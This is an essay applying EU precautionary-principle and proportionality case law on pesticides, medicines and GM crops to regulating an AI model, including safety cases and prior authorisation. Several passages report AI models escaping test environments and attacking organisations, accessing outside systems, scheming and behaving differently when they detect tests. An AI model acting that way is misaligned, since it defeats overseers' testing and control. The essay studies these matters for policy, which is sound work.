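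The Commission had also banned many leaf sprays, which EFSA had never examined because its mandate covered only treated seeds and granules. The General Court allowed precautionary measures against untested uses if the Commission could reasonably assume that they posed similar risks to the tested ones. The studies on both sides were too weak to support the assumption that the insecticide might move down through the plant from the leaves. But the court upheld the ban because spray might land on the soil, from which roots would absorb it and carry it up through the plant.

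The Commission had even less direct evidence about amateur gardeners, and neither side could show how often these gardeners misused the products. In an EU-wide survey, 34% of respondents read pesticide labels only sometimes or never, and nobody inspects private gardens. The Court of Justice accepted that amateurs were more likely than professionals to ignore the instructions, and that this could justify banning such toxic substances for amateur use. The Court thus allowed the Commission to rely on a prediction about human behaviour with rather modest support, although the prediction concerned ordinary carelessness, and a survey could measure at least part of that.

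### Medicines, paraquat and GM maize

The phrase "solid and convincing evidence" comes from *Artegodan v Commission* (2002), an earlier case that the Commission lost in the Court of First Instance. Several companies had challenged its decision to withdraw appetite suppressants related to amphetamines. The Commission had reviewed these medicines in 1996, after a study linked appetite suppressants to an often fatal lung disease. It kept them on the market with amended product information, because patients lost 2 to 5 kg on average during short-term treatment. In 2000 it ordered their withdrawal, saying they did not work in the long term.

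The Commission admitted that it had no new data on whether the medicines worked. Its expert committee had already known in 1996 that patients regained the weight after stopping treatment. The Commission argued that doctors had since reached a consensus that only lasting weight loss counted. The court annulled the decisions, holding that a new scientific criterion cannot justify withdrawal by itself, even if the medical community agrees on it. It made an exception for an authority that acknowledges in detail that its original assessment was wrong, but the Commission insisted that its 1996 assessment had been right.

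The court protects an authorised medicine in this way because the manufacturer has already proved that the benefits outweigh the risks, and because the authorisation expires after five years unless the authority renews it. During that period, the court presumes that the balance remains favourable unless there is solid evidence to the contrary. Withdrawing a medicine without such evidence also leaves doctors with fewer treatments to choose from. To overcome the presumption, an authority needs new data that raise serious doubts about safety or efficacy and make the overall balance unfavourable.

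*Artegodan* is weaker authority than it looks, because the court also annulled the decisions on the ground that the Commission had no power to take them. The Court of Justice dismissed the Commission's appeal in 2003 on that point alone. But the General Court adopted the *Artegodan* standard of proof in *Bayer* and kept the requirement of new data. The Commission had a stronger case on bees than on appetite suppressants, because the legislature had tightened the criteria for pesticides and researchers had produced new findings.

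In 2007, the same court ruled for Sweden in its challenge to the Commission's approval of paraquat, a highly toxic weedkiller. As the General Court later summarised the ruling, solid evidence that reasonably raises doubts about a substance's safety is in principle enough to refuse approval. The Commission may approve a problematic substance with restrictions on its use, but it must first meet the strictest standard of proof in these cases by establishing "beyond a reasonable doubt" that the restrictions will make that use acceptable.

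In *Fidenato* (2017), a case about genetically modified (GM) maize, prior approval did raise the standard of proof. The EU had authorised MON 810 maize, but Italy banned its cultivation in 2013 and prosecuted farmers who planted it. The European Food Safety Authority found no new scientific evidence to support emergency measures. EU law on GM food allows such measures where it is "evident" that an authorised product is likely to pose a serious risk. The Court of Justice held that a member state cannot avoid that condition by invoking the precautionary principle. It pointed out that GM products undergo a full scientific assessment before anyone may sell them.

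| Action | Evidence the authority needs | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to approve a pesticide | Solid evidence that reasonably raises doubts about its safety | Paraquat (2007) |
| Approve a problematic pesticide with restrictions | Proof beyond a reasonable doubt that the restrictions make its use acceptable | Paraquat (2007) |
| Review an approved pesticide | No new scientific evidence | *Bayer* appeal (2021) |
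| Restrict an approved pesticide | New data, amounting to solid and convincing evidence that reasonably raises doubts about whether it meets the approval criteria | *Bayer* (2018), *Bayer* appeal (2021) |
| Extend the restriction to an untested use | Reasonable grounds to assume a risk similar to that of the tested uses | *Bayer* (2018), *Bayer* appeal (2021) |
| Withdraw an authorised medicine | New data raising serious doubts that make the balance of benefits and risks unfavourable | *Artegodan* (2002) |
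| Impose an emergency ban on an authorised GM crop | An evident likelihood of serious risk | *Fidenato* (2017) |

The standards differ mostly because the legislation differs. The precautionary principle cannot explain the difference, since it applies to all these products. Medicines law requires weighing benefits against risks, whereas the rule on bees covers only exposure and effects on colonies. The GM law uses the word "evident", while the pesticide law requires only that the Commission conclude that the criteria are no longer met.

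Standards can even vary within a single law. Besides its review clause, the pesticide regulation has an emergency clause for cases in which it is "clear" that an approved substance is likely to pose a serious risk, and a clause on treated seeds that requires "substantial concerns" about such a risk. Bayer complained that the Commission had in effect taken emergency measures under the less demanding review clause. The Court of Justice found no sign that the review clause's conditions were unmet. An authority with several powers can therefore choose the one its evidence supports, provided it follows the procedure for that power.

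### What follows for a released AI model

A general-purpose AI model needs no official approval before its release in the EU, so its developer never has to prove to an authority that the model's benefits outweigh its risks. The developer therefore cannot claim the presumption that protected the appetite suppressants. There is also less reason to require new data, because that requirement protects an earlier official conclusion, and most models don't have one. In the virus case, the Commission could probably rely on tests that already existed when the model was released.

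The position might change if the Commission had already examined the model and accepted the developer's safeguards. The developer could then argue, as in *Artegodan*, that the Commission may not reach the opposite conclusion from the same evidence. It would be harder for the developer to argue that it had a right to rely on the old testing methods. The General Court rejected a similar argument from Bayer because the Commission had never given a precise assurance that the methods would stay the same.

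The lack of prior approval also creates a problem for the Commission. In *Bayer*, the doubt concerned specific approval criteria, and the burden of proof could return to the company because the law had originally placed it there. An AI developer has no approval criteria to satisfy. Unless the AI Act gives it a comparable duty to show that its model is safe, the Commission itself would have to justify the restriction, and raising a reasonable doubt for the developer to dispel would not be enough. The developer might compare itself to a maker of fortified food, whose product is lawful until the authorities identify a real risk.

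The rules in *Bayer* on incomplete assessments and pending studies depend less on the pesticide legislation. Both courts derived them from the precautionary principle, so they should apply to AI as well. If the developer in the virus case asked for 18 months to run a laboratory trial, the Commission would not have to leave the model unfiltered until the results were available.

The Commission would still need solid evidence before refusing to wait, and its mixed test results are weaker than what EFSA had. EFSA had identified high risks for some uses and unanswered questions about others, so the Commission did not have to rely on the unanswered questions alone. An AI developer would certainly dispute that better answers in a written exercise lead to a working virus, whereas nobody disputed that the death of many bees could harm a colony. The Commission might therefore do best to gather evidence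 on the link between written answers and a working virus.

The developer might also point out that millions of people had used the model without causing an outbreak. Like the bee monitoring data, that record could cast some doubt on worrying test results but could not show that the model was safe. It is weaker evidence than the bee data in one respect, because farmers expose bees to pesticides every season, whereas very few of the model's users would try to make a virus. A long period without an attack would therefore be likely even if the model could help someone carry one out.

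## Requiring developers to show that a system is safe

In the virus case, the Commission has to justify an order against a model that people already use. A legislature could instead forbid developers to release such a model until they show that its risk is acceptable. Under this approach, called prior authorisation, the mixed test results would keep the unfiltered model off the market.

### How the EU approves pesticides

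The EU must approve a pesticide's active substance, the ingredient that acts on the pest, before member states can authorise products that contain it. At both stages the applicant must show that the substance or product has no harmful effect on human health and no unacceptable effect on the environment.

*Fact or Fiction?* (Paulini, 2020) describes the steps. The company sends its studies to a member state, which drafts an assessment. EFSA then gives its conclusions, the Commission drafts a regulation, and a committee of member states votes on it. The company pays for the studies, whether it carries them out itself or commissions them from a laboratory.

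Paulini calls the system hazard-based. If a substance has certain harmful properties, such as causing cancer, the EU normally refuses it even if careful use would make the risk small. It can make a temporary exception when farmers have no other way to control a serious danger to plants. A similar rule for AI would keep a model off the market if it could explain how to make a virus, whatever filters the developer added. The main AI proposals are less strict because they are based on risk, so they give credit for filters.

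### *Blaise* and the complaint about self-testing

On 27 September 2016, Mr Blaise and 20 other people damaged cans of glyphosate weedkiller in shops in Ariège, France. At their trial they invoked the precautionary principle. The criminal court asked the EU's highest court whether the pesticide regulation violated that principle, partly because applicants produce the safety studies and nobody has to repeat them independently.

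In *Blaise and others*, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2019) upheld the regulation. It held that the legislature must ensure that authorities have enough information to assess the risks. The court reasoned that making applicants supply the studies follows from their burden of proof and ensures that nobody presumes a pesticide to be harmless.

The court relied on other rules to address bias. Applicants must show that a reliable institution carried out each study using accepted scientific methods, and they must submit the peer-reviewed literature of the past ten years. Authorities must consider independent evidence that contradicts the applicant's studies, and must not automatically give the applicant's studies more weight. If the file is inadequate, they must ask for more information. If the applicant still hasn't proved its case, they must refuse the application, and they don't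 need a second assessment to do so.

The defendants also complained about the lack of long-term toxicity tests for finished products. The regulation doesn't list such tests, but the court said that authorities must check that the applicant's material is enough to exclude long-term toxicity given current knowledge, and that "cursory tests" would not suffice. An applicant may therefore have to address a danger even if the law doesn't prescribe a particular test for it.

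The judges asked only whether the legislature had made a manifest error, and declined to judge the regulation by what had happened with glyphosate. Paulini criticises them for not considering whether companies might leave out unfavourable results, as critics had alleged in that case. The literature requirement is little help with a new substance, because the applicant is normally the only source of data.

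Leaving out results can make a harmful product look safe. If each study has a 20% chance of wrongly clearing a harmful product, a company that runs five has a 67% chance of getting at least one reassuring result (1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 0.67), and it could submit only that one. A 2019 EU regulation, which took effect in 2021, addresses this by requiring companies to notify the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) of the studies they carry out or commission to support an application. It also lets the European Commission ask EFSA to commission its own studies in cases of serious controversy. An AI regulator could likewise require developers to register safety tests before running them.

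Even with test registration, an authority would not learn some of what employees know. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees warned executives about poor security months before the company's models escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations. Executives replied that testing had to move quickly to release the models on time. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems. An authority that saw only the company's official test results might not have learned of the warning.

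### Affirmative safety

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposed a similar burden of proof for the most advanced AI. Regulators would list the main risks and set a maximum probability for each, and developers would have to present evidence that they were keeping each risk below its maximum. The paper's illustrative limits are 1 in 100,000 for a major security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock.

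These limits don't specify a time period. One in 100,000 per year is a different standard from one in 100,000 per model, especially if companies release dozens of models a year. The nuclear standard that Wasil and colleagues cite as a precedent is clearer, because reactor designers must show that the expected frequency of core damage is less than once in 10,000 years.

Testing alone could hardly establish such a low probability. By the reasoning applied earlier to 300 failed attempts to get a virus protocol, evaluators would need about 300,000 independent failed attempts to conclude with 95% confidence that the chance of success was below 1 in 100,000 per attempt. They would still have to estimate how many people would try.

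Wasil and colleagues therefore want evidence from inside the model as well. In one test they suggest, some models follow instructions only when they infer that someone is watching, while others always follow them. The developer sees only cases where both types behave the same way, and must tell them apart by examining their internals. Success would suggest that the developer's tools can detect deception. Regulators could also ask how the developer trained the model, how well it protects the model from theft, and whether it could respond to an emergency. Wasil and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that research on model internals had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a developer's case that its model is safe.

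### The parts of a safety case

A developer could present this evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and makers of aircraft and cars also use them. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapted the idea to decisions about whether to train or deploy an AI model. A safety case is a form of prior authorisation only if someone has the power to reject it and stop the activity.

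In the virus case, a short version might look like this.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Releasing the model keeps the yearly risk of a biological attack below the regulator's limit |
| Setting | This version, on the developer's own servers, with unfiltered access only for vetted laboratories |
| Hazardous event | An amateur gets working instructions for making a virus |
| Argument | Filters block nearly all dangerous requests, and staff who monitor use catch most of the others in time |
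| Evidence | Outside experts' attempts to defeat the filters; trials of how quickly staff notice planted requests |
| Remaining risk | Some disguised requests will succeed, and a named executive accepts responsibility for that risk |

This is a control argument, in which the developer claims that safeguards prevent harm even if the model is capable of it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, list two alternatives. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model lacks the dangerous capability, which would be hard to maintain here because the model helped amateurs with some of the written exercises. In an alignment argument, the developer claims that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful.

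The argument has to explain how the pieces of evidence combine. Suppose the filters miss 1% of dangerous requests and the staff, tested separately, miss 10%. If the two fail independently, 0.1% of dangerous requests get past both. But if the staff also miss every request that the filters miss, perhaps because those requests look like vaccine research, 1% get past both. A reviewer who saw only the two test results could be wrong about the combined miss rate by a factor of ten.

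### Criticism from safety engineers

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that AI researchers use the term "safety case" but have adopted too little of the method. In other industries, engineers start a safety case when they begin designing a system and keep revising it until they retire the system. AI safety cases mostly concern the decision to deploy a finished model, and the usual argument is that the model is safe because testers found nothing wrong. Aircraft engineers run tests too, but they also justify the design choices that make a crash unlikely.

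For the virus case, this would mean explaining what the developer did about dangerous biology texts in the training data, as well as how it filtered the finished model's answers. The criticism seems right, though it is hard to apply to an existing model, because the developer can't change its design choices without retraining it.

Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the company already wanted to do, and cite the official inquiry into the 2006 loss of a British military aircraft over Afghanistan. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence about risk instead of writing safety cases. Feakins and colleagues reply that preparing a proper safety case includes collecting such evidence throughout development. This answers Greenblatt's objection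 only if the people writing the case are free to conclude that the system is unsafe.

### OpenAI's adoption of safety cases

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". This check would come much earlier than pesticide approval, which controls sale and use. An earlier check makes sense for models that might cause harm during training or testing.

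The guidelines also guard against safety that exists only on paper. According to Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, a colleague from outside the group that wrote the safety case must look for flaws in it and assess the risk independently, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. Auditors need enough access to check the argument. Training stops automatically if staff do not acknowledge a priority safety alert in time.

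By 18 November, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moved from research to use by staff, and again before release. This is a form of prior authorisation, but the reviewers answer to OpenAI, the company that wants to train the model.

Those reviewers may not be independent. OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, including Jasmine Wang, who co-led the safety case programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak and to work with outside experts. This is one side of a dispute, but a dissenting report is less useful if its author fears losing a job over it.

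On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed an industry-wide rule. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), developers would agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The proposal depends on several companies following the same rules, since a company that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors. It is milder than the ban on superintelligence that two members of the US Congress have proposed, because a developer with adequate safeguards could continue.

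Once a model reached a certain level of capability, its developer would have to produce evidence that the model is safe, even if nobody had shown that it was dangerous. One suggested measure of capability is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. The first safety check would concern how well people can monitor the model. But the proposal does not yet set a standard of proof, because it does not define the first capability threshold or the evidence needed to pass the check.

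### Whether anyone can prove that a system is safe

The main objection to all these schemes is that nobody can prove the absence of risk, which is why EU judges do not let authorities demand such proof. If a developer had to rule out every way someone might misuse a model, no model would qualify.

Supporters reply that the developer only has to show that the risk is acceptable. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), by Marie Davidsen Buhl and colleagues, uses "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk. British safety regulation similarly requires companies to make risks as low as reasonably practicable. A company may stop when further precautions would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

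This reply defeats the literal objection, but someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. In 2025, Stelling and colleagues graded the published safety frameworks of twelve AI companies, and all scored below 25% for defining how much risk the company would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, for example, promised not to deploy highly capable models until the company had "sufficiently minimized" their risks. Developers and regulators can always disagree about whether such a standard has been met. The British test also needs an upper limit on risk, because a risk could remain intolerable after the company had taken every practicable precaution.

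The objection can apply again if the limit is very strict. In the earlier example of 10,000 models, a model that passed the test still had a 0.2% chance of causing the loss, which is over 200 times the 1 in 100,000 limit that Wasil and colleagues suggest for biological weapons. If no better evidence were available, the authority would have to refuse every model, including the 9,900 harmless ones. A duty to show acceptable safety would then amount to a ban until the science improved. A legislature might want such a ban for the most dangerous systems, but it should choose one deliberately.

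A developer that can't show that a model is safe for everyone to use may still be able to show that it is safe for fifty vetted laboratories to use. A safety case applies only to a stated setting, much as the EU may approve a pesticide with conditions on its use.

### Immature science and models that recognise tests

AI developers have fewer established methods than reactor designers. OpenAI acknowledges that it is hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity. In August 2026, after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during a test, the company admitted that its safety rules were outdated, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

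Some of the weaknesses are easier to fix than others. The median score in the study by Stelling and colleagues was 18%, but a company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. It would have scored 75% on governance, which includes audits and who makes decisions, but only 39% on analysing and evaluating risks. This may be because companies can copy governance from other industries, while the methods for analysing AI risks are still under development. The scores measure written commitments, not what companies do in practice.

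A regulator could therefore demand independent audits now, but it would need to be more careful about demanding a reliable probability of catastrophe. When the science is immature, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof, but that doesn't settle who should bear it. In *Bayer*, the burden returned to the company even though there were no agreed tests for meeting it. The case for placing the burden on AI developers is stronger when the harm would be irreversible and the developer chooses to create the risk.

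A model may behave better when it detects a test, which could make the results misleading. Those results would still help the developer if the authority has to prove danger. If the developer has to prove safety, it must also show that its tests are valid, much as pesticide applicants must validate their methods of analysis. In its September guidelines, OpenAI asks staff to track whether models recognise tests and adapt to them.

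This problem affects alignment arguments more than control arguments. Feakins and colleagues cite research in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, a testing organisation, used a training method to cut scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. If the model had merely learned to recognise the tests, the true rate could be higher. A filter that runs separately from the model can block its answer whether or not the model recognises a test. Developers who can't yet trust their models' behaviour in tests will therefore find a control argument easier to defend.

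### Whether only large companies could comply

Prior authorisation may favour large companies, because much of the cost of a safety case does not depend on a company's revenue. If a safety case cost €5 million to prepare, that would be 0.05% of annual revenue for a company with €10 billion in revenue and 10% for one with €50 million.

The available rankings give only indirect evidence of this effect. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked Anthropic first and gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, which came last. Meta is much larger than Anthropic but came fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh despite ample funding. Companies' priorities evidently matter as well as their money, and the index did not measure the cost of compliance.

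A legislature could limit the problem by applying the duty only to the most capable models, which already cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. A €5 million safety case would add little to that. Wasil and colleagues confine their proposal to such systems, and Buhl and colleagues exclude companies that only build products on someone else's model.

A control argument based on filters or monitoring would fail for an open-weight model, however much its developer spent, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without those safeguards. The developer would have to show instead that the model lacked the dangerous capability, or that it would keep refusing to help after users had modified it.

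## Proportionality between the evidence and the measure

An authority that has enough evidence to act against a risk still has to choose a measure. EU courts examine this choice under the principle of proportionality and add conditions when the measure is precautionary.

### The three limbs

In *Afton Chemical Limited v Secretary of State for Transport*, a case about a fuel additive, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2010) repeated its usual proportionality test. A measure must be appropriate for achieving a legitimate aim (suitability). If several measures are appropriate, the authority must choose the least onerous (necessity). The measure's disadvantages must not be disproportionate to the aim (balance). In complex technical fields, judges annul a measure only if it is manifestly inappropriate.

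The limbs require different kinds of evidence. Suitability concerns the measure itself, so proof that a model can help someone make a virus does not show that a filter would stop it. For necessity, the authority has to compare its measure with milder ones, as the Commission did in *Bayer*, the case about insecticides and bees. The legal database BAILII publishes the full judgment, in which the General Court went through the companies' alternatives:

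- Monitoring programmes would collect data about the risk but would not prevent it.
- Farmers might ignore warning labels, and inspectors could hardly check.
- Filters on sowing machines let the finest dust through.
- Deflectors, which direct the dust away from bees, had an unknown effect and did nothing about insecticide in nectar and pollen.

A developer who proposes a milder measure will therefore probably have to show that it would work about as well. The court even upheld the ban on amateurs using the insecticides indoors, though it thought proper indoor use was unlikely to endanger bees. It reasoned that some people might take the product outside, and that a complete ban gave more certainty than relying on the user's conscience. The Commission could make a similar argument against an AI developer's offer to forbid dangerous requests in its terms of use.

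On balance, the General Court gives environmental protection precedence over economic interests, even when companies suffer substantial losses. That rule would help the Commission less in the virus case, because filters that obstruct vaccine research harm health as well as cost money. The insecticide makers similarly argued that farmers would switch to older products, which might harm bees more. The court accepted that some farmers would switch, but the study the companies had commissioned did not examine the effect on bees. A developer would likewise need evidence of how much research the filters would block.

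### Consistency and equal treatment

Precautionary measures must also be non-discriminatory, transparent and consistent with similar measures. Companies have found it hard to challenge measures on these grounds. Afton complained that the EU had restricted its additive but not a closely related one. It lost because it could not show that anyone used or imported the other additive in the EU. In *Bayer*, Syngenta pointed to another insecticide, chlorantraniliprole, which the Commission had approved without applying the new approach to bee risks. The General Court replied that the older approval criteria still governed that application, and that one example did not establish a practice.

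An AI developer might have a better argument if a competitor's model had produced similar test results and the Commission had taken no action. The Commission could still treat the two developers differently if, for example, the competitor already vetted its customers.

### The fipronil case

The Commission must also examine the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting. It lost most of a case over BASF's insecticide fipronil because it had not done so.

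Fipronil belongs to a different chemical family from the neonicotinoids, but the Commission reviewed them together after losses of bee colonies. It asked EFSA to reassess the risks to bees, and on 14 August 2013 it restricted fipronil. From 16 August, farmers could use it only in greenhouses and on the seeds of leeks, onions, shallots and cabbage-family vegetables harvested before flowering. Member states had to amend or withdraw their authorisations by the end of the year. A separate ban on selling and using most treated seeds took effect on 1 March 2014.

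BASF sued over the EU Commission's restrictions on fipronil. According to AgroPages' *BASF challenges EU Commission’s restriction of fipronil use*, the company argued that bees were declining for many reasons, that the restrictions would not help them, and that the Commission had ignored valid studies and applied precaution disproportionately.

The press release *The General Court confirms the validity of the restrictions* (General Court of the European Union, 2018) announced the result. Its title refers to the neonicotinoids, but in BASF's case the court annulled the restrictions on use and the instruction to member states. The Commission had adopted them without first comparing the possible consequences of action and inaction for the various interests at stake, which breached the precautionary principle itself. The ban on treated seeds survived for a procedural reason. BASF did not sell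 such seeds, so the ban did not directly concern the company, which therefore had no right to challenge it.

The ruling does not mean that fipronil was safe for bees. It came almost five years after the restrictions. Agri-Pulse's *European court backs neonicotinoid restrictions* reports that the ruling would not affect growers, because BASF had decided not to renew fipronil's registration as a seed treatment.

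The Commission could have met the requirement with little effort. On the same day, the General Court held in *Bayer* that an internal note to the responsible commissioner was enough. An annex to the note summarised the companies' study of what a ban would do to the economy, jobs and the environment. It also stated that the Commission had no complete overview of alternative products and that environmental groups wanted a total ban. The court required the Commission to learn about the likely effects and take them into account, but not to produce a formal report or precise figures, because an authority that knew all the consequences would not need the precautionary principle.

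The Commission had not investigated whether earlier national restrictions had hurt farmers, either. Germany, France, Italy and Slovenia had suspended some uses of neonicotinoids for several years and had not reported any ill effects, and the court let the Commission rely on that. Syngenta objected that "if one does not look one will not find", which seems a fair criticism. The court treated missing evidence about the costs of a restriction as reassuring, though it had refused to treat missing evidence about harm to bees that way.

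Bozzini and Stokes (2018), in *Court Upholds Restrictions on Neonicotinoids*, point out that the Commission's own 2017 guidance is stricter. It calls for a proportionate impact assessment for every decision that invokes the precautionary principle, which they read as requiring a formal assessment. A developer could cite that guidance, though the judgment in *Bayer* suggests that a careful note would satisfy the court. For the filters, the note might estimate how many legitimate researchers they would obstruct, how long vetting would take, and what could happen if the model stayed unfiltered. Writing it would take far less time than a laboratory trial, so urgency would be a weak reason to omit it.

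### The fuel additive in *Afton*

Afton's group made MMT, a manganese compound that raises the octane level of petrol. In 2009 the EU limited MMT in fuel to 6 mg of manganese per litre from 2011 and 2 mg from 2014, because it might harm health and damage engines and emission controls. Afton said the limits amounted to a ban.

The evidence on MMT was poor. No public or independent body had scientifically assessed its effects on health, and industry studies reached very different conclusions depending on whether carmakers or MMT producers had carried them out. The Commission's impact assessment had proposed neither a ban nor a numerical limit. A committee of the European Parliament had recommended a ban without stating its scientific basis. However, Parliament later held a workshop on MMT, at which Afton spoke, and considered several critical studies.

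The Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the limits. It found that legislators had faced serious doubts about whether MMT was harmless, and that test methods had been difficult or impossible to develop. Afton also objected that no science supported the specific limits. The court answered that nobody could calculate a safe level while the nature of the harm was uncertain.

*Afton* is hard to reconcile with the fipronil ruling on the need to examine a measure's consequences. The company complained that legislators had never examined the disadvantages for owners of older cars, and the court upheld the limits without identifying any such examination. The best explanation may be that in *Afton* Parliament and the Council were making a law, after a Commission impact assessment that did not bind them, whereas the Commission restricted fipronil under powers that a law had given it. An order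 to an AI developer would also come from the Commission, so the fipronil ruling is the safer guide.

### What "provisional" means without an end date

The court called the MMT limit temporary, although it had no expiry date. The Commission had to develop a test method and report by the end of 2012. It would then revise the limit based on the results, under scrutiny by Parliament and the Council. It could lower the limit to zero if the risk assessment justified that, but could raise it only if the assessment supported an increase. The limit would stay in force if the Commission never finished the work.

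An authority must therefore be willing to revise a provisional measure as evidence arrives, and the revision may make it stricter. The Commission had promised to start reviewing the neonicotinoid restrictions within two years, and they became stricter. According to Agence Europe's *General Court stresses principle of precaution to justify restrictions*, national experts had by April 2018 approved extending the ban to all field crops, with only permanent greenhouses exempt.

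This arrangement suits AI less well because a developer may replace a model within months, whereas farmers may use an insecticide for decades. A restriction that the Commission reviews after two years could therefore last for the model's entire commercial life. An order could avoid this by setting an early review date and stating which test results would end the restriction. None of these cases requires such a date, but including one would make the order less burdensome and easier to defend.

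### A scale of AI measures

The Commission might consider six measures for an advanced model, listed here roughly from lightest to most severe.

| Measure | Main costs | How reversible it is | What the developer might propose instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Staff time; possible leaks of confidential information | The duty can end at once, but nobody can take back leaked information | Reporting only serious incidents |
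| Outside testing | Fees, staff support and access to confidential systems; delay if testing comes before release | Easy to stop, though lost time is gone | Internal tests that an outside auditor checks |
| Added safeguards | Engineering work; blocked requests from legitimate users | The developer can usually remove a filter quickly | A narrower filter, or monitoring of suspicious accounts |
| Delayed release | Lost sales, and benefits that users receive later | The delay can end any day, but its costs remain | Early access for a small group of vetted users |
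| Withdrawal | Lost revenue; disruption for businesses that built products on the model | A hosted model can return, but its customers may not; downloaded copies stay in use | Switching off the dangerous function, or serving only vetted customers |
| Halt to training | Idle computers and staff; lost ground to competitors | Training can resume from a saved copy, but competitors may have moved ahead | Closer monitoring, or training without internet access |

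The order is only approximate, because the burden also depends on how long a measure lasts and how many people it affects. If delaying a release costs €22 million a day, as assumed earlier, a one-week delay costs about €155 million. A clumsy filter that costs users and the developer €1 million a day would cost €365 million over a year, making it the heavier measure even though the model stays on sale.

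The measures also work at different stages. Incident reports reveal harm or near misses after they happen, so they would do little against a single catastrophic attack. Safeguards on a released product can't prevent harm that a model causes during training or testing. The developer's milder proposal may fail for the same reason. In the virus case, serving only vetted customers might replace filters, but only if an amateur could not use a stolen account.

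### Whether weaker evidence suffices for lighter measures

It seems reasonable that an authority should need less evidence to require reports than to withdraw a model. The threshold formula supports this for equally effective measures, since a less burdensome one is worthwhile at a lower probability of harm, but the cases support it only in part.

The clearest support comes from *Bayer*, where the General Court said it would be "entirely illogical" to require the same certainty for opening a review as for restricting a product. A review burdens a company but doesn't stop sales. By analogy, the Commission should need less evidence to order outside testing than to order filters.

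*Afton* is a second, weaker example. Legislators limited only MMT, which researchers had studied for years, but required a label on fuel containing any metallic additive, including additives that, according to Parliament, nobody had studied. The Court upheld both rules, but it justified the label mainly by the consumer's right to information. Drivers needed to know about the additives because using them could invalidate a car's warranty, whether or not the additives harmed anyone's health.

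The cases give less support to requiring stronger evidence for stricter restrictions. The pesticide regulation lets the Commission either amend or withdraw an approval, and the General Court stated one standard of proof for both. It considered the extent of the restrictions separately, as a question of proportionality. Proportionality can still limit a measure. For example, the responsible commissioner said in 2013 that a total ban on neonicotinoids would not be justified, because EFSA had identified some safe uses.

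The small burden on Afton may also help explain why such poor evidence was enough. Its sales to a few EU countries made up less than 0.5% of worldwide MMT sales in 2008, and the Court mentioned this when it rejected the complaint about the level of the limits. The ruling therefore only weakly supports a measure that would cost an AI company billions. But the Court did not say that a larger burden would have required better evidence.

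The idea that each stricter AI measure needs stronger evidence is inferred from the balancing limb of the proportionality test, but EU judges have not laid it down as a rule. Even a light restriction needs more than conjecture to support it.

### Proportionality in the AI Act and its critics

The AI Act applies a similar idea to whole categories of AI. Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* describes four tiers. The Act bans uses with unacceptable risk, such as social scoring, and imposes extensive duties on high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications. Chatbots and some other systems mainly face transparency duties, and most AI faces no new duties. Teichmann reads the bans as precaution and the lower tiers as proportionality, and proposes matching controls to the severity and uncertainty of a risk.

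The bans are a poor guide to how much evidence a severe measure needs. Teichmann says legislators prohibited these uses because they conflict with values such as dignity and privacy. Someone who considers social scoring inherently degrading can support a ban without a study showing that harm is likely, whereas the case for restricting the virus model depends on what the model can do.

Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the EU AI Act is less proportionate than it appears because it lacks a risk-benefit analysis, relies little on empirical evidence, and sorts systems into fixed categories instead of judging them case by case. Ebers concludes that the Act regulates some areas too heavily and others too lightly, and considers its separate category for general-purpose models inconsistent with a truly risk-based approach. Ebers nevertheless favours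 risk-based regulation and thinks that guidelines, standards and codes of practice can correct these faults. CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, supported the research.

The criticism that risk categories ignore benefits is strong, because a system's category does not indicate how much good it does. But fixed categories let companies know in advance which duties apply. The fipronil ruling partly solves this problem for individual orders. If the Commission restricts a particular model on precautionary grounds, it should have to consider what users would lose, even if legislators never weighed those benefits when they wrote the category.

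### When only a severe measure would work

The hardest cases arise when the evidence is weak and no mild measure would help. Suppose the developer in the virus case plans to publish the model's weights next week. Anyone who downloads them could remove the filters, and reports of misuse would come too late. Only an order to hold back publication would preserve the Commission's ability to choose a measure later.

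The necessity part of the proportionality test favours the Commission because no milder option would protect the public. The irreversibility of the harm also supports acting on weaker evidence, as in *Pfizer*, though that evidence must still be more than conjecture. The mixed test results might meet that standard, particularly if evaluators could explain why success in the written exercises matters in a laboratory.

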